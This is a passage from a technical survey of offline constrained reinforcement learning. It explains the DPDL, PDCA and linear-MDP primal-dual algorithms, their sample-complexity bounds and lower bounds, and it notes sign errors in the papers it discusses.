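and m is the number of constraints. N comes from the linear program for the CMDP, which has |S| flow equations and m cost limits. A standard result says that such a program has an optimal solution with at most |S| + m positive entries. Without cost limits, this means one action per state, the familiar deterministic policy. Each cost limit adds at most one more pair. In the machine example N is 3, and the optimal policy uses exactly three pairs: (cool, run), (hot, run) and (hot, rest). With 1,000 states, 50 actions and two constraints, N is 1,002, although the table has 50,000 pairs.

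The concentrability coefficient C* is the smallest ψ for which an optimal policy meets both limits. For the machine with τ = 1/4 and the coin-tossing operator's log, the optimal policy has density ratios of 5/3, 1 and 2 at its three pairs, so C* is 2. At ψ = 2, the search excludes always-run, whose largest ratio is 4, and the careful policy, whose largest ratio is 8/3, but it includes their mixture, which is the optimal policy.

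Le and colleagues needed the log to cover every sequence of policies, whereas DPDL needs it to cover only one optimal policy and one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the threshold. The second policy is needed because the Slater condition must hold inside the restricted set.

### The saddle point and its updates

Like COptiDICE, DPDL works with density ratios, and it has a multiplier V(s) for each flow equation and λ_i for each cost limit. The Lagrangian is

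L = E( V(s_0) ) + (1/(1−γ)) · E_D( w(s, a) · ( r + Σ_i λ_i ( (1−γ)(τ_i − κ) − c_i ) + γV(s') − V(s) ) )

where κ is an amount by which DPDL tightens every threshold. The algorithm looks for a saddle point, maximising over w and minimising over V and λ. Since L consists of averages over starting states and the log, one starting state and one logged tuple give an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

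Turning ratios into a policy requires the occupancy w·d^D, and the learner does not know d^D. DPDL therefore uses part of the log to estimate it:

d̂(s, a) = max( share of tuples with (s, a), ς ), with ς = φ(1−γ)²ε / (200Nψ)

The floor ς prevents division by zero for pairs that are missing from the log. It hardly distorts the result. The ratios add up to at most Nψ, so the pairs at the floor together contribute at most φ(1−γ)²ε/200 to the estimated occupancy.

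The algorithm then goes once through the rest of the log, keeping a table x(s, a) = w(s, a) d̂(s, a)/(1−γ). For each tuple it makes three changes:

1. It adjusts V at the starting state, s and s' by an ordinary gradient step and cuts off values beyond a fixed limit.
2. It multiplies each λ_i by an exponential factor, as the 2019 method does, and scales all of them down if their sum exceeds 8/φ.
3. It multiplies x(s, a) by an exponential factor that depends on ( r + Σ_i λ_i(…) + γV(s') − V(s) ) / d̂(s, a), then rescales the table to respect the limits on the ratios.

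The paper prints V(s) and V(s') in each other's places in the third gradient, although its Lagrangian has them in the right order.

The second and third changes are steps of mirror descent, which here measures the size of a step by Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared distance. This matters for x because dividing by d̂ makes the gradient very large at rare pairs. In a multiplicative update, the squared gradient at each pair is weighted by the current x(s, a). The average of this weighted square over the log is then at most on the order of Nψ/(φ²(1−γ)³), however rare the rarest pair is. The sample size depends on N through this bound.

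Each tuple in this pass is new to the algorithm, so it is independent of the current values of x, V and λ. The 2019 proof lacked this independence.

DPDL averages x over all iterations and sets π̂(a | s) = x̄(s, a) / Σ_{a'} x̄(s, a'). This gives a single policy that samples a new action at each step, rather than a mixture of policies like those from the 2019 method and PEDI. The bound on expected cost therefore applies to the deployed policy itself.

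### Tightening the threshold

If an algorithm exceeds its threshold by at most κ, running it with the threshold τ − κ gives a policy that meets τ. Bai, Bedi and colleagues used this idea in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021), for CMDPs with a simulator that returns a next state for any state-action pair. Their method needed samples in proportion to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier method with zero violation.

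The lower threshold costs some reward. Mix the optimal policy with π̄, giving π̄ the weight (1−γ)κ/φ. The mixture's expected cost is at most τ − κ. With step rewards between −1 and 1, total rewards differ by at most 2/(1−γ), so the mixture loses at most

2κ/φ

This bound is usually pessimistic. For the machine, φ is 1/8 and the bound is 16κ, but the true loss is 2κ/3, because the optimal mixture reduces the weight of always-run from 1/4 to 1/4 − κ.

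DPDL sets κ = 5φε, which limits this loss to 10ε. The cap on the multipliers keeps the excess over the tightened threshold below 5φε. Since the λ_i may add up to 8/φ, well above the optimal multipliers, the penalty for breaking a limit can outweigh any reward a policy gains by doing so. Once the value of x̄ is within ε/2 of the saddle point, the excess is at most about 2.7φε. The true cost is then at least 2.2φε below τ, and the total loss of reward is at most about 11ε.

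### How much data the theorem requires

For any ψ ≥ C* and ε up to 1/(10(1−γ)), DPDL meets every threshold and loses reward of order ε, with probability at least 1−δ. If ψ is within a constant factor of C*, the number of tuples it needs is of the order of

N C* / ( φ² (1−γ)⁴ ε² )

up to a factor of log( ψ|S||A|m/δ ). The number of constraints enters by addition, through N, whereas Chen, Zhang and Wen quote a bound for Bai and colleagues' method that is proportional to m|S||A|.

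The factor 1/φ² appears because the algorithm has to control costs to within about φε, not just ε. Since costs can't be negative, φ is at most (1−γ)τ, so it is small when τ is a small probability.

The constants are very large. Estimating d^D alone takes 5.12 million times Nψ/(φ²(1−γ)⁴ε²) tuples, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. For the two-state machine with ψ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2 × 10^13 tuples, and even with that many, the proof allows a reward loss of 1.1 out of 1.5. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how many tuples DPDL needs in practice.

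A user must also supply the margin φ. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, a 2025 paper on learning with a simulator, notes that φ is hard to estimate in practice but that any positive lower bound on it works. A smaller bound requires more data.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data exact compliance needs when a simulator is available. They call a result with J_c ≤ τ + ε relaxed feasibility and one with J_c ≤ τ strict feasibility, terms that *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also uses for learning with fresh data. For strict feasibility, Vaswani et al. tighten the threshold by φε/20, the same quantity as in DPDL apart from the constant. Their margin ζ has the units of J_c and equals φ/(1−γ) for the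 largest possible φ. The table converts their results.

| Result | Source of data | Samples, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| J_c ≤ τ + ε, Vaswani and colleagues | Simulator | \|S\|\|A\| / ( (1−γ)³ε² ) |
| J_c ≤ τ, Vaswani and colleagues | Simulator | \|S\|\|A\| / ( φ²(1−γ)³ε² ) |
| J_c ≤ τ, DPDL | Log | N C* / ( φ²(1−γ)⁴ε² ) |
| Lower bound, Chen, Zhang and Wen | Log | N C* / ( (1−γ)³ε² ) |

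The first row matches the requirement for reinforcement learning without constraints, so if a small violation is allowed, the constraint adds almost nothing to the data needed. Zero violation takes 1/φ² times as much data, or 100 times as much at φ = 0.1. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor. An error of φε in the estimated cost can make the optimal policy appear to violate the constraint, and switching to another policy can then lose ε in reward. For long-run average rewards, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound with the same inverse-square dependence on the margin.

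The lower bound with 1/φ² also applies to offline algorithms run on a log in which every pair is equally common, because a simulator algorithm could generate such a log and then run the offline algorithm on it.

### Why offline learning needs this much data

The last row of the table comes from a theorem about every possible offline algorithm. For any algorithm and any number of tuples n, there is a CMDP with concentrability at most C on which at least one of two things happens. Either the expected loss of reward is at least of the order of

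√( N C / ( (1−γ)³ n ) )

(or 1/(1−γ), if that is smaller), or the expected violation, summed over all constraints, is at least a constant. DPDL avoids the second outcome if δ is small enough, so the first applies. Setting the loss to ε and solving for n gives the bound in the table. The same bound applies to an algorithm that allows small violations, unless their expected sum reaches that constant.

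The hard instances consist of many copies of a small decision problem. In each copy, an action leads to a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward −1, where the system stays for about 1/(1−γ) steps. There are three kinds of action:

- The neutral action e leads to either state with probability 1/2.
- Each action a_i leads to the good state with probability (1 + ϖ)/2 or (1 − ϖ)/2, and the learner doesn't know which.
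- Each a_i has a partner b_i, which leads to the good state with probability (1 − ϖ/2)/2, slightly less than even.

The constraints require the policy to use a_i no more often than b_i, and b_i with probability at most 1/(4K), where K is the number of such pairs of actions in a copy. If a_i is favourable, its gain outweighs the loss from b_i, and the best policy uses both as often as the constraints allow. If a_i is unfavourable, the best policy uses neither. Without the constraints, a learner could choose one favourable action in each copy and ignore the rest. The constraints spread the optimal policy over many pairs, so the learner has to find out about nearly all of them.

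A rough count of the tuples needed gives the rate. Let M be the total number of unknown biases. Detecting a bias of ϖ takes about 1/ϖ² observations of that action, and each action makes up about (1−γ)/(MC) of the logged tuples, so the log must contain about MC/((1−γ)ϖ²) tuples. Getting a fixed fraction of the biases wrong lowers the reward by about ϖ/(1−γ). Setting this loss equal to ε makes the count MC/((1−γ)³ε²), where M is proportional to the number of constraints. The proof replaces this count with Fano's inequality, which limits how well any procedure can identify one of many similar distributions.

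According to a remark in the appendix, a small change to these instances gives them a Slater margin of constant size. Apart from the dependence on φ, the lower bound is thus smaller than DPDL's upper bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Vaswani and colleagues closed the corresponding gap for simulators with an exponent of 3 on 1/(1−γ), which suggests that DPDL's upper bound is loose.

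### No zero violation without a margin

The second lower bound concerns a single constraint with no slack. For any algorithm, there is a feasible CMDP, again with concentrability at most C, on which the expected violation is at least of the order of

√( |S| C / ( (1−γ)³ n ) )

or 1/(1−γ), if that is smaller.

This construction has no reward. In each of many states, the learner chooses between two actions. The first leads to a costly or a harmless state with equal probability, and the second leads to the costly state slightly more often. The threshold equals the expected cost of always choosing the first action, so only that policy meets it. With a finite dataset, the learner can't reliably tell the two actions apart if the difference between them is small enough.

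More data reduces the violation, but no finite number of tuples guarantees zero violation. Tightening the threshold τ doesn't help because no policy can meet a tighter one. Raising τ slightly would create a margin, but a policy that meets the raised threshold may still slightly exceed the original.

### When C* is unknown

The theorem assumes ψ ≥ C*, but C* depends on the optimal policy, which the learner doesn't know. Setting ψ too high only increases the data requirement, in proportion to ψ. Setting it too low can exclude every optimal policy. Let ε_approx be the reward lost through this restriction, that is, the difference between the best safe policy overall and the best safe policy in the restricted set. If the restricted set still has a Slater margin, Chen, Zhang and Wen guarantee a reward within order ε of the best in the set, but for the cost they guarantee only

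J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + ε_approx

With the coin-tossing operator's log, lowering ψ from 2 to 1.5 reduces the reward of the best safe policy in the set from 1.5 to 1.25. The bound then allows a cost of 0.5, twice the threshold. The violation arises because the price player's limits come from the unrestricted problem, so breaking a constraint slightly to regain lost reward may improve the algorithm's objective.

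The proof in the appendix bounds the excess by φε_approx/4, which is 0.008 in this example instead of 0.25. The proof also subtracts the slack left by the tightening, so there is no violation if ε_approx is below about 9ε.

To find a suitable ψ, Chen, Zhang and Wen start with a low value and double it. After each run of DPDL, they use fresh tuples from the log for two checks:

1. The learned table x, corrected for the error in d̂, must nearly satisfy the flow equations, so that it describes how a real policy would behave.
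2. The estimated costs must not exceed the tightened thresholds by more than 3φε.

If ψ ≥ C*, both checks succeed with high probability, so a failure means that ψ is too low. The search stops when two consecutive runs pass and the second earns little more reward than the first. This works because the best reward in the restricted set rises with ψ until ψ reaches C*, and a small gain from the last doubling limits what further doublings could add. The proof allows the search to stop even when the gain is 500 times the tolerance used inside DPDL, or about 33 times the tolerance that the user asked for.

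With probability at least 1−δ, the search returns a policy that meets every threshold, with ψ at most 4C*. The policy's loss of reward is on the order of (C*/ψ)ε. If the search stops at a ψ far below C*, the loss can be much larger than ε, but the policy still meets every threshold. For ε below some value that depends on the problem, the search reaches C*.

Unlike the main theorem, the checks provide evidence about the particular policy the algorithm found. The proof that a policy passing both checks meets the thresholds does not use C* or the Slater condition. It therefore holds even if the user has overestimated φ, although the search may then fail to find a policy that passes.

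The cautious operator's log doesn't cover the optimal policy, so C* is infinite and the bound on reward guarantees nothing. Any finite ψ excludes policies that run a hot machine. The careful policy is the best one left at both ψ = 2 and ψ = 4, so the search would stop with that policy once ε is small enough. The user gets a safe policy that earns 4/3 instead of 3/2.

### Data from a single trajectory

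The results so far assume independent tuples. Chen, Zhang and Wen also analyse a log of one long trajectory from a fixed behaviour policy. They assume uniform ergodicity, which means that the trajectory keeps returning to all its states and its distribution approaches a stationary one at a uniform rate. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) makes the same assumption about its trajectory data. This assumption excludes a trajectory that ends permanently in a catastrophe.

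Each tuple depends on earlier ones, which have already influenced x, V and λ, so the gradient estimates are biased. The proof pairs each tuple with the values of x, V and λ from some steps earlier. If the gap is long enough, the tuple is almost independent of those values, and if the step size is small, the values have changed little since. The required gap is roughly the mixing time t_mix, the number of steps after which the starting state has little influence on the current one.

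DPDL then gives the same guarantee, including zero violation, from a trajectory that is longer by a factor of t_mix², up to logarithmic factors. If the user has a good upper estimate of the mixing time and sets the step size accordingly, the factor falls to about t_mix. For a process that takes 1,000 steps to mix, this reduces the data needed from about a million times as much to about 1,000 times as much.

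## 2023: guarantees with general function classes

DPDL stores a table entry for every state-action pair, and its data requirement grows with the number of states. In CarRacing, a state is a colour image and hardly any image occurs twice, so a table is useless. The learner has to fit functions that generalize across similar images. The 2019 method does this, but its proof assumes Bellman completeness. Hong and colleagues knew of no other guarantee for constrained offline learning with general function classes. Their Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm (PDCA) replaces completeness with weaker conditions.

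### Where completeness comes from

Adding functions to F can break completeness but never realizability (Zanette, 2022, *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*; *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, 2022).

Completeness is needed because of squared errors. An obvious estimate of Q_c^π is the f in F with the smallest average of ( f(s, a) − c − γf(s', π) )² over the log. But each tuple contains only one of the possible next states, so this average equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of γf(s', π). The learner can then lower this average by choosing an f that varies too little between next states.

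Suppose there is no discounting and an action leads with equal probability to a harmless final state with a cost of 0 or a bad one with a cost of 1. Half the log entries record the action, and the rest are split equally between the two final states. The correct function assigns the final states values of 0 and 1 and has an average squared error of 1/8. Values of 1/4 and 3/4 reduce the error to 1/16, so even with unlimited data, the learner would underestimate the cost of the bad state by a quarter.

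A standard correction subtracts the smallest squared error that any function in F achieves on the same targets. This removes the variance, but the correction is exact only if F contains T^π f, which is the completeness condition.

### Coverage and realizability are not enough

*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) conjectured that no algorithm can learn efficiently from coverage and realizability alone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved this with an example in which only the first action matters. One action leads to a state with a known reward. The other leads at random to one of many intermediate states, and from there to either final state X, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or final state Y, which gives 0.

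The intermediate states are of two kinds, which look alike. The gamble reaches only the "planted" ones. The others lead to Y or to a third final state, Z, and no policy can reach them. The log nevertheless contains both kinds, but no tuple that starts in Z. The learner has to find out which of two worlds it is in:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
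| Probability that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that any other intermediate state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Shares of logged moves that end in X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Better first action | Known reward | Gamble |

The last moves have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner can tell the worlds apart only by seeing the same intermediate states repeatedly, which rarely happens when there are many states. Any algorithm that uses fewer than about S^(1/3) tuples, where S is the number of states, loses reward of order 1/(1−γ) in at least one of these problems. This holds even though no policy visits a state-action pair at any step more than 16 times as often as the pair appears in the log, and a class of two functions contains the value functions of all policies.

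The same example applies to constraints if its rewards are treated as costs. The gamble then has J_c = γ²/(4(1−γ)) in world 1 and twice that in world 2. If the threshold is halfway between these values, the learner can't tell whether the gamble is allowed. Foster and colleagues note that their bound also covers this task, which here means evaluating a single fixed policy.

Hong and colleagues assume known reward and cost functions. Z has a different reward in each world of the example, so knowing the reward function would reveal which world is the true one. But a small change restores the difficulty for γ above 2/3. In the changed example, Z gives a known reward of 1 for one step and then leads to X or Y, with probabilities that depend on the world.

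A log from real policies would not contain unreachable states. For such logs, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound on the number of tuples needed, proportional to the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where C bounds the density ratios at each step. The middle term is about a million at C = 640 but only 4 at C = 64, so the bound is weak when coverage is good.

### Adding a class of density ratios

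Giving the learner a second class, W, that contains the density ratio of an optimal policy gets around this result. In the example, the gamble's density ratio is zero outside the planted states, so knowing the ratio would be enough to identify those states. This is consistent with the lower bound. Without prior knowledge, W needs a function for every possible set of planted states, so log |W| is proportional to S, and the data requirement grows with log |W|. The assumption helps only if the designer knows enough about the problem to keep W small.

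For learning without constraints, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* used this assumption to remove the need for completeness, with a sample size that grows as 1/ε⁶. Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023) reduced the growth to 1/ε² in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*. PDCA takes its reward estimate from their algorithm, A-Crab.

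### The two critics

In each round, PDCA estimates the reward and each cost of its current policy π with a critic, a rule that picks one function from F. For a cost c, the critic uses two averages over the log:

E(π, f) = max_{w∈W} | E_D( w(s, a) · ( f(s, a) − c − γf(s', π) ) ) |

A(π, f) = E_D( f(s, π) − f(s, a) )

E is the largest average Bellman error under any of the weightings in W. It is a maximum because errors at different pairs can cancel under one weighting but not another. The errors are not squared, so the randomness of s' averages out and F need not be complete. The advantage term A measures how much higher the values of f are for the actions of π than for the logged actions.

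The reward critic, which has r in place of c, minimises 2E + A, and the cost critic minimises 2E − A. Among functions that fit the logged data equally well, the reward critic therefore selects one that assigns π a low value relative to the behaviour policy, and the cost critic selects one that assigns π a high cost. This gives the two-sided pessimism of PEDI without an explicit uncertainty term.

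Suppose we evaluate the always-run policy on the cautious operator's log, which has no record of a hot machine running. Suppose also that F contains every function with values from 0 to 2, and that W is rich enough to force an exact fit on the logged pairs. The fit then determines every value except x, the value of running a hot machine. For cost, the estimate of J_c is x/2 and A is x/4, so the cost critic sets x = 2 and estimates J_c as 1, which is correct. The reward critic sets x = 0 and estimates J_r as 1, half the true value.

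The pseudocode of the main algorithm has a plus sign in the cost critic, but the defining equation, the proof and the practical version all have a minus sign. The plus sign would give x = 0 and make always-run appear to have zero constraint cost.

### Prices, policies and the mixture

PDCA uses its critics to guide the policy and a separate off-policy estimate ĥ_i of each cost J_{c_i}(π_k) to set the Lagrange multipliers. If every estimate is within its threshold, all multipliers are 0. Otherwise, PDCA sets the multiplier for the constraint with the largest estimated excess to B, the limit on the multipliers' sum, and the others to 0. It can choose the multipliers greedily because it chooses the policy first. The 2019 method set its multipliers before choosing the policy, so it had to change them gradually.

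The policy player doesn't know the next price, so it has to be the cautious one. Hong and colleagues allow any update with low regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight. A standard choice is the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the probability of each action by

exp( η ( f(s, a) − Σ_i λ_i g_i(s, a) ) )

and rescales, where f is the reward critic's function, the g_i are the cost critics' functions and η is a step size. After K rounds, PDCA returns an equal mixture of all its policies, so the guarantee again limits an average over policies.

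The margin φ has the same units as in DPDL, meaning that some policy has J_c at most τ − φ/(1−γ). For the machine with τ = 1/4, φ is 1/8 and the recommended budget, B = 1 + 1/φ, is 9. The Lagrange multiplier jumps between 0 and 9, and it must equal 9 in about one round out of 14 to average the optimal 2/3.

### What the evaluation step assumes

Hong and colleagues assume an evaluation procedure whose error is at most a constant times

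( C/(1−γ) ) · √( log(|F|/δ) / n )

given coverage and realizability. Here C bounds the root mean square of the density ratio over the log. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues shows that no procedure can achieve this in general, so the assumption adds something to the theorem.

The paper's example is an analysis by Zanette, whose error bound has an additional factor of 1/(1−χ). The number χ, between 0 and 1, measures how far F is from complete. For each function f in F, divide the error of the best approximation of T^π f in F by the Bellman error of f; χ is the largest such ratio. Completeness means χ = 0. At χ = 0.7 the bound is about three times as large, and offsetting the increase takes about 11 times as much data. In the example of Foster and colleagues, χ is 1 and the bound is infinite. PDCA thus tolerates some incompleteness, but its stated sample size omits the additional data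 this requires.

W can instead include the density ratio of every candidate policy. Minimising E alone then gives an accurate estimate of J_c, since the error of that estimate is an average Bellman error over the policy's own occupancy. This requires a larger W and a much stronger assumption about it.

### From a near saddle point to a bound on cost

The proof shows that the returned mixture π̂ and the average prices λ̂ form a near saddle point of the Lagrangian:

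L(π, λ̂) ≤ L(π̂, λ) + ξ

for every policy π whose density ratio is in W and all prices λ that add up to at most B. Setting π = π⋆ and λ = 0 gives J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π⋆) − ξ.

For the cost, the argument that improved the 2019 bound to ω/(B − λ⋆) carries over, with ξ in place of ω and the sum Λ of the optimal prices in place of λ⋆. Since the margin ensures Λ ≤ 1/φ,

J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + ξ / ( B − 1/φ )

With B = 1 + 1/φ, the excess is at most ξ.

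A larger budget B would give a better safety guarantee. The statistical part of ξ is proportional to B, so raising B to 2/φ at most doubles it, while the denominator grows from 1 to 1/φ. The bound on the excess therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1/(2φ). For the machine, this factor is 4, but the bound on lost reward becomes up to twice as large.

### The main theorem and the 2019 bound

With B = 1 + 1/φ and enough rounds, PDCA guarantees with probability at least 1−δ that J_r(π̂) is at least J_r(π⋆) minus order ε and J_c(π̂) is at most τ plus order ε, if n is at least of the order of

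C² log( m|F||Π||W|/δ ) / ( (1−γ)⁴ φ² ε² )

where m is the number of constraints and Π is the class of candidate policies. The totals omit the factor (1−γ). With γ = 0.99, φ = 0.1, C² = 4 and an allowed error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 100, this is 4 × 10^10 tuples, before the logarithm and an unstated constant.

| | Le and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every sequence of policies, largest density ratio | Every single policy, root mean square ratio |
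| Value class F | Complete | Contains the value functions of all policies |
| Density-ratio class W | None | Contains the ratio of an optimal policy |
| Evaluation of costs | FQE, with a proof | Any procedure with the assumed accuracy |
| Growth of n with γ and ε, for fixed B and φ | 1/( (1−γ)^10 ε² ) | 1/( (1−γ)⁴ ε² ) |

At γ = 0.99, the entries in the last row differ by a factor of 10^12. The full improvement is larger, because the 2019 requirement also grows as B⁶ when B is large. Under the sharper argument above, B can be of order 1/φ, so the 2019 requirement grows as 1/φ⁶, compared with 1/φ² for PDCA. If the margin is unknown, the 2019 cost bound requires B of order 1/((1−γ)ε), and n then grows as 1/ε⁸.

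Replacing the largest density ratio with its root mean square also matters because the root mean square can be much smaller. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, with numbers added here, one logged tuple in 10,000 shows an action that the policy takes one time in 100. The largest ratio is 100, but the root mean square is only 1.4. The error bound still has a second term, proportional to the largest value C_∞ of any function in W, which is not included in the stated sample size. Controlling that term requires a further C_∞ log(…)/((1−γ)²φε) tuples, which can dominate the total when W allows very large ratios.

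The factor log |Π| can itself grow as ε shrinks. The natural policy gradient builds each policy from the sum of all earlier critics, so the number of policies it could produce grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε², so a simple count gives a total sample requirement that grows as 1/ε⁴. This doesn't happen if F consists of linear functions of a fixed set of features, because the sums are then linear in the same features.

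In the practical version, Hong and colleagues also depart from the theory by letting W contain every function between 0 and a chosen C_∞, which turns the maximum in E into a simple formula. When each logged pair is different, the weights can pick out individual tuples, so the randomness of s' no longer averages out. With continuous states, log |W| is also infinite, and the theorem does not cover this version. In small random CMDPs, PDCA still did better than the 2019 method.

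### Without a margin, and with zero violation

If the problem has no known Slater margin, the bound Λ ≤ 1/φ is not available. The proof instead uses the fact that two policies' rewards differ by at most 1/(1−γ), which gives

J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + ξ/B + 1/( B(1−γ) )

To make the last term equal to ε, PDCA needs B = 1/((1−γ)ε). The statistical error must then shrink as ε² instead of ε, and n grows as

C² log( m|F||Π||W|/δ ) / ( (1−γ)⁶ ε⁴ )

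Up to constants, this is less than the main theorem requires when φ/(1−γ), the margin in units of J_c, is smaller than ε. A user with a very small margin is therefore better off ignoring it.

Hong and colleagues say this variant also covers the case where W lacks the ratio of an optimal policy. PDCA then competes with the best feasible policy whose ratio is in W. The formal statement in the appendix still lists the original assumption, but the lemma behind it requires only one feasible policy whose ratio is in W.

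Like DPDL, PDCA tightens the threshold to achieve zero violation. It tightens it by an amount of order φε and uses a budget of order 1/φ. The sample size has the same order as in the main theorem, but W must also contain the density ratio of an optimal policy for a much stricter threshold, tightened by a fixed fraction of the margin. The proof needs this because it compares π̂ with a mixture of π⋆ and the stricter policy, and the near saddle point only allows comparisons with policies whose density ratios are in W. It uses a mixture because π⋆ itself may violate the slightly tightened threshold.

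### Why the log must cover every policy tried

The main theorem requires W to contain only one policy's density ratio, but the offline data must cover every candidate policy. The coverage requirement comes entirely from the player that chooses the Lagrange multipliers.

The policy player needs to know only how π_k compares with π⋆. For cost, the critic ensures that

(1−γ) ( J_c(π_k) − J_c(π⋆) ) ≤ E_{π⋆}( g(s, π_k) − g(s, π⋆) ) + statistical error

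where E_{π⋆} averages over the states that π⋆ visits, weighted by its occupancy. An exact identity splits the left-hand side into this average, two average Bellman errors and a difference between two advantage terms. One Bellman error is over the log and the other over the occupancy of π⋆. With the density ratio of π⋆ and the constant function 1 in W, 2E bounds their sum. The true Q_c makes E zero, so the critic's choice, which minimises 2E − A, can't do worse than the true Q_c, and the advantage terms cancel what remains. No step uses the states that π_k visits.

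Without constraints, this argument is enough to bound how much less reward A-Crab earns than any policy whose ratio is in W, however badly the log covers the policies A-Crab tries. If one of those policies uses an action missing from the log, the critic may rate it far too low, in which case the algorithm moves on to another policy.

The price player faces a different question. Its regret against fixed prices λ is the average over rounds of

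Σ_i (λ_{k,i} − λ_i) ( τ_i − J_{c_i}(π_k) )

where λ_{k,i} is the price on constraint i in round k. This depends on whether π_k itself exceeds the threshold, and a comparison with π⋆ can't settle that. The cost critic's pessimistic function can't settle it either, because errors in both directions do harm. Suppose a policy costs 0.2 less than τ but appears to exceed it. PDCA charges the full price, which adds 0.2B to that round's regret against a price of 0. For the machine with B = 9 this is 1.8, more than the reward of the optimal mixture. If a policy costs 0.2 more than τ but appears allowed, PDCA charges nothing, which adds 0.2B to the regret against the full price.

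Overestimated costs weaken the reward bound, which comes from comparing the multipliers with λ = 0, while underestimated costs weaken the cost bound, which comes from comparing them with the full budget. With a single constraint, an evaluation that never underestimates cost would therefore preserve the cost bound even for policies that the logged data covers poorly, and accurate evaluation of every policy would be necessary only for the reward bound.

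Hong and colleagues expect that removing the requirement that the data cover every policy will take pessimistic cost estimates and a different strategy for the player that sets the Lagrange multipliers. PEDI already needed coverage of only π⋆, by using the same inflated costs for planning and for setting the multipliers, but it was limited to models that are linear in known features. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) and *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* later removed the requirement, the second for general function classes.

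## 2024–2026: guarantees when the data cover only one good policy

For a log to cover every candidate policy, including the dangerous ones, someone must have taken dangerous actions often enough to show their consequences. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and Zhang, Peng and colleagues, in *Safe and Efficient* (2024), both call this impractical for safety problems. PDCA needed such a log because it updates its Lagrange multiplier according to whether each intermediate policy exceeds the threshold. Since 2024, four papers have removed this requirement, each by making a different assumption instead.

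### Linear models

In *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, Hong and Tewari (2024) assume a linear MDP. Every state-action pair has a known vector z(s, a) of d features, and transitions, rewards and costs are linear in it:

P(s' | s, a) = z(s, a) · ψ(s'), r(s, a) = z(s, a) · θ_r and c(s, a) = z(s, a) · θ_c

The learner is given θ_r and θ_c but not ψ. In this model the Bellman operator maps any function to a linear function of the features, so the class of linear functions is complete and contains every policy's value functions. The tabular setting is the special case with one feature per state-action pair.

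Let u^π be the average of z(s, a) over the occupancy of π. Then

(1−γ) J_c(π) = θ_c · u^π

so d numbers determine the cost. The algorithm searches for a good vector u alongside a good policy, and the price player looks only at u. It compares θ_c · u with (1−γ)τ, which requires no estimate of what the current policy would do. Another player penalises any mismatch between u and the policy. (The pseudocode has a sign reversed in the price player's step. As printed, it would charge for the constraints that u meets and not for those it breaks.)

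The vector u must be a weighted average of logged feature vectors,

u = (1/n) Σ_k g_k z(s_k, a_k), with |g_k| ≤ C*

where C* bounds the density ratio of π⋆ and g_k plays the part of a density ratio for tuple k. Attaching the same weights to the recorded next states gives an estimate of where u leads. Coverage enters the proof only once: some u of this form must be close to u^{π⋆}. Setting each g_k to the density ratio of π⋆ gives one within order C*√(log(d/δ)/n).

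The method builds on an algorithm by Gabbianelli and colleagues for learning without constraints, which needed 1/ε⁴ samples because it ran an inner loop for every outer step and used fresh tuples each time. Hong and Tewari reuse the whole log in every step, so their error bound must hold for all u and all policies at once. This looks difficult, since u has as many free weights as the log has tuples. But d of the logged feature vectors are enough to express all the others, with coefficients between −2 and 2, so only d free numbers remain. With the margin φ in the same units as for DPDL, the algorithm returns a near-optimal policy with J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + ε from a number of tuples of the order of

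C*² d³ / ( φ² (1−γ)⁴ ε² )

up to logarithms. The powers of φ, 1−γ and ε are the same as for PDCA. The factor d³ makes the method useful only when a few features describe the problem. For a plain table with 1,000 states and 50 actions, d³ is about 10^14, whereas DPDL's requirement grows with N, which is about 1,000.

A second version of the theorem replaces coverage of state-action pairs with coverage of features. With Λ the average of z zᵀ over the data distribution and Λ† its pseudoinverse, it requires u^{π⋆} to lie in the range of Λ and

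(u^{π⋆})ᵀ (Λ†)² u^{π⋆} ≤ C*

A policy can meet this condition even if it uses pairs that are missing from the log, as long as their features are combinations of logged ones. In the tabular case, the left-hand side is the sum of the squared density ratios, which is 7.8 for the machine's optimal policy and the coin-tossing operator's log. Gabbianelli and colleagues use a weaker condition, with Λ† in place of its square. The left-hand side in the tabular case is then the mean squared ratio, which is 1.7 in this example, but their algorithm needs Λ as an input.

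Feature coverage doesn't help with a danger that is absent from the data. If the cost is 0 at every state-action pair in the data distribution, θ_c is orthogonal to the features of all those pairs, and therefore to u^π for every policy π that the features cover. Every covered policy then has a cost of exactly 0, so the theorem doesn't apply to any policy with a positive cost.

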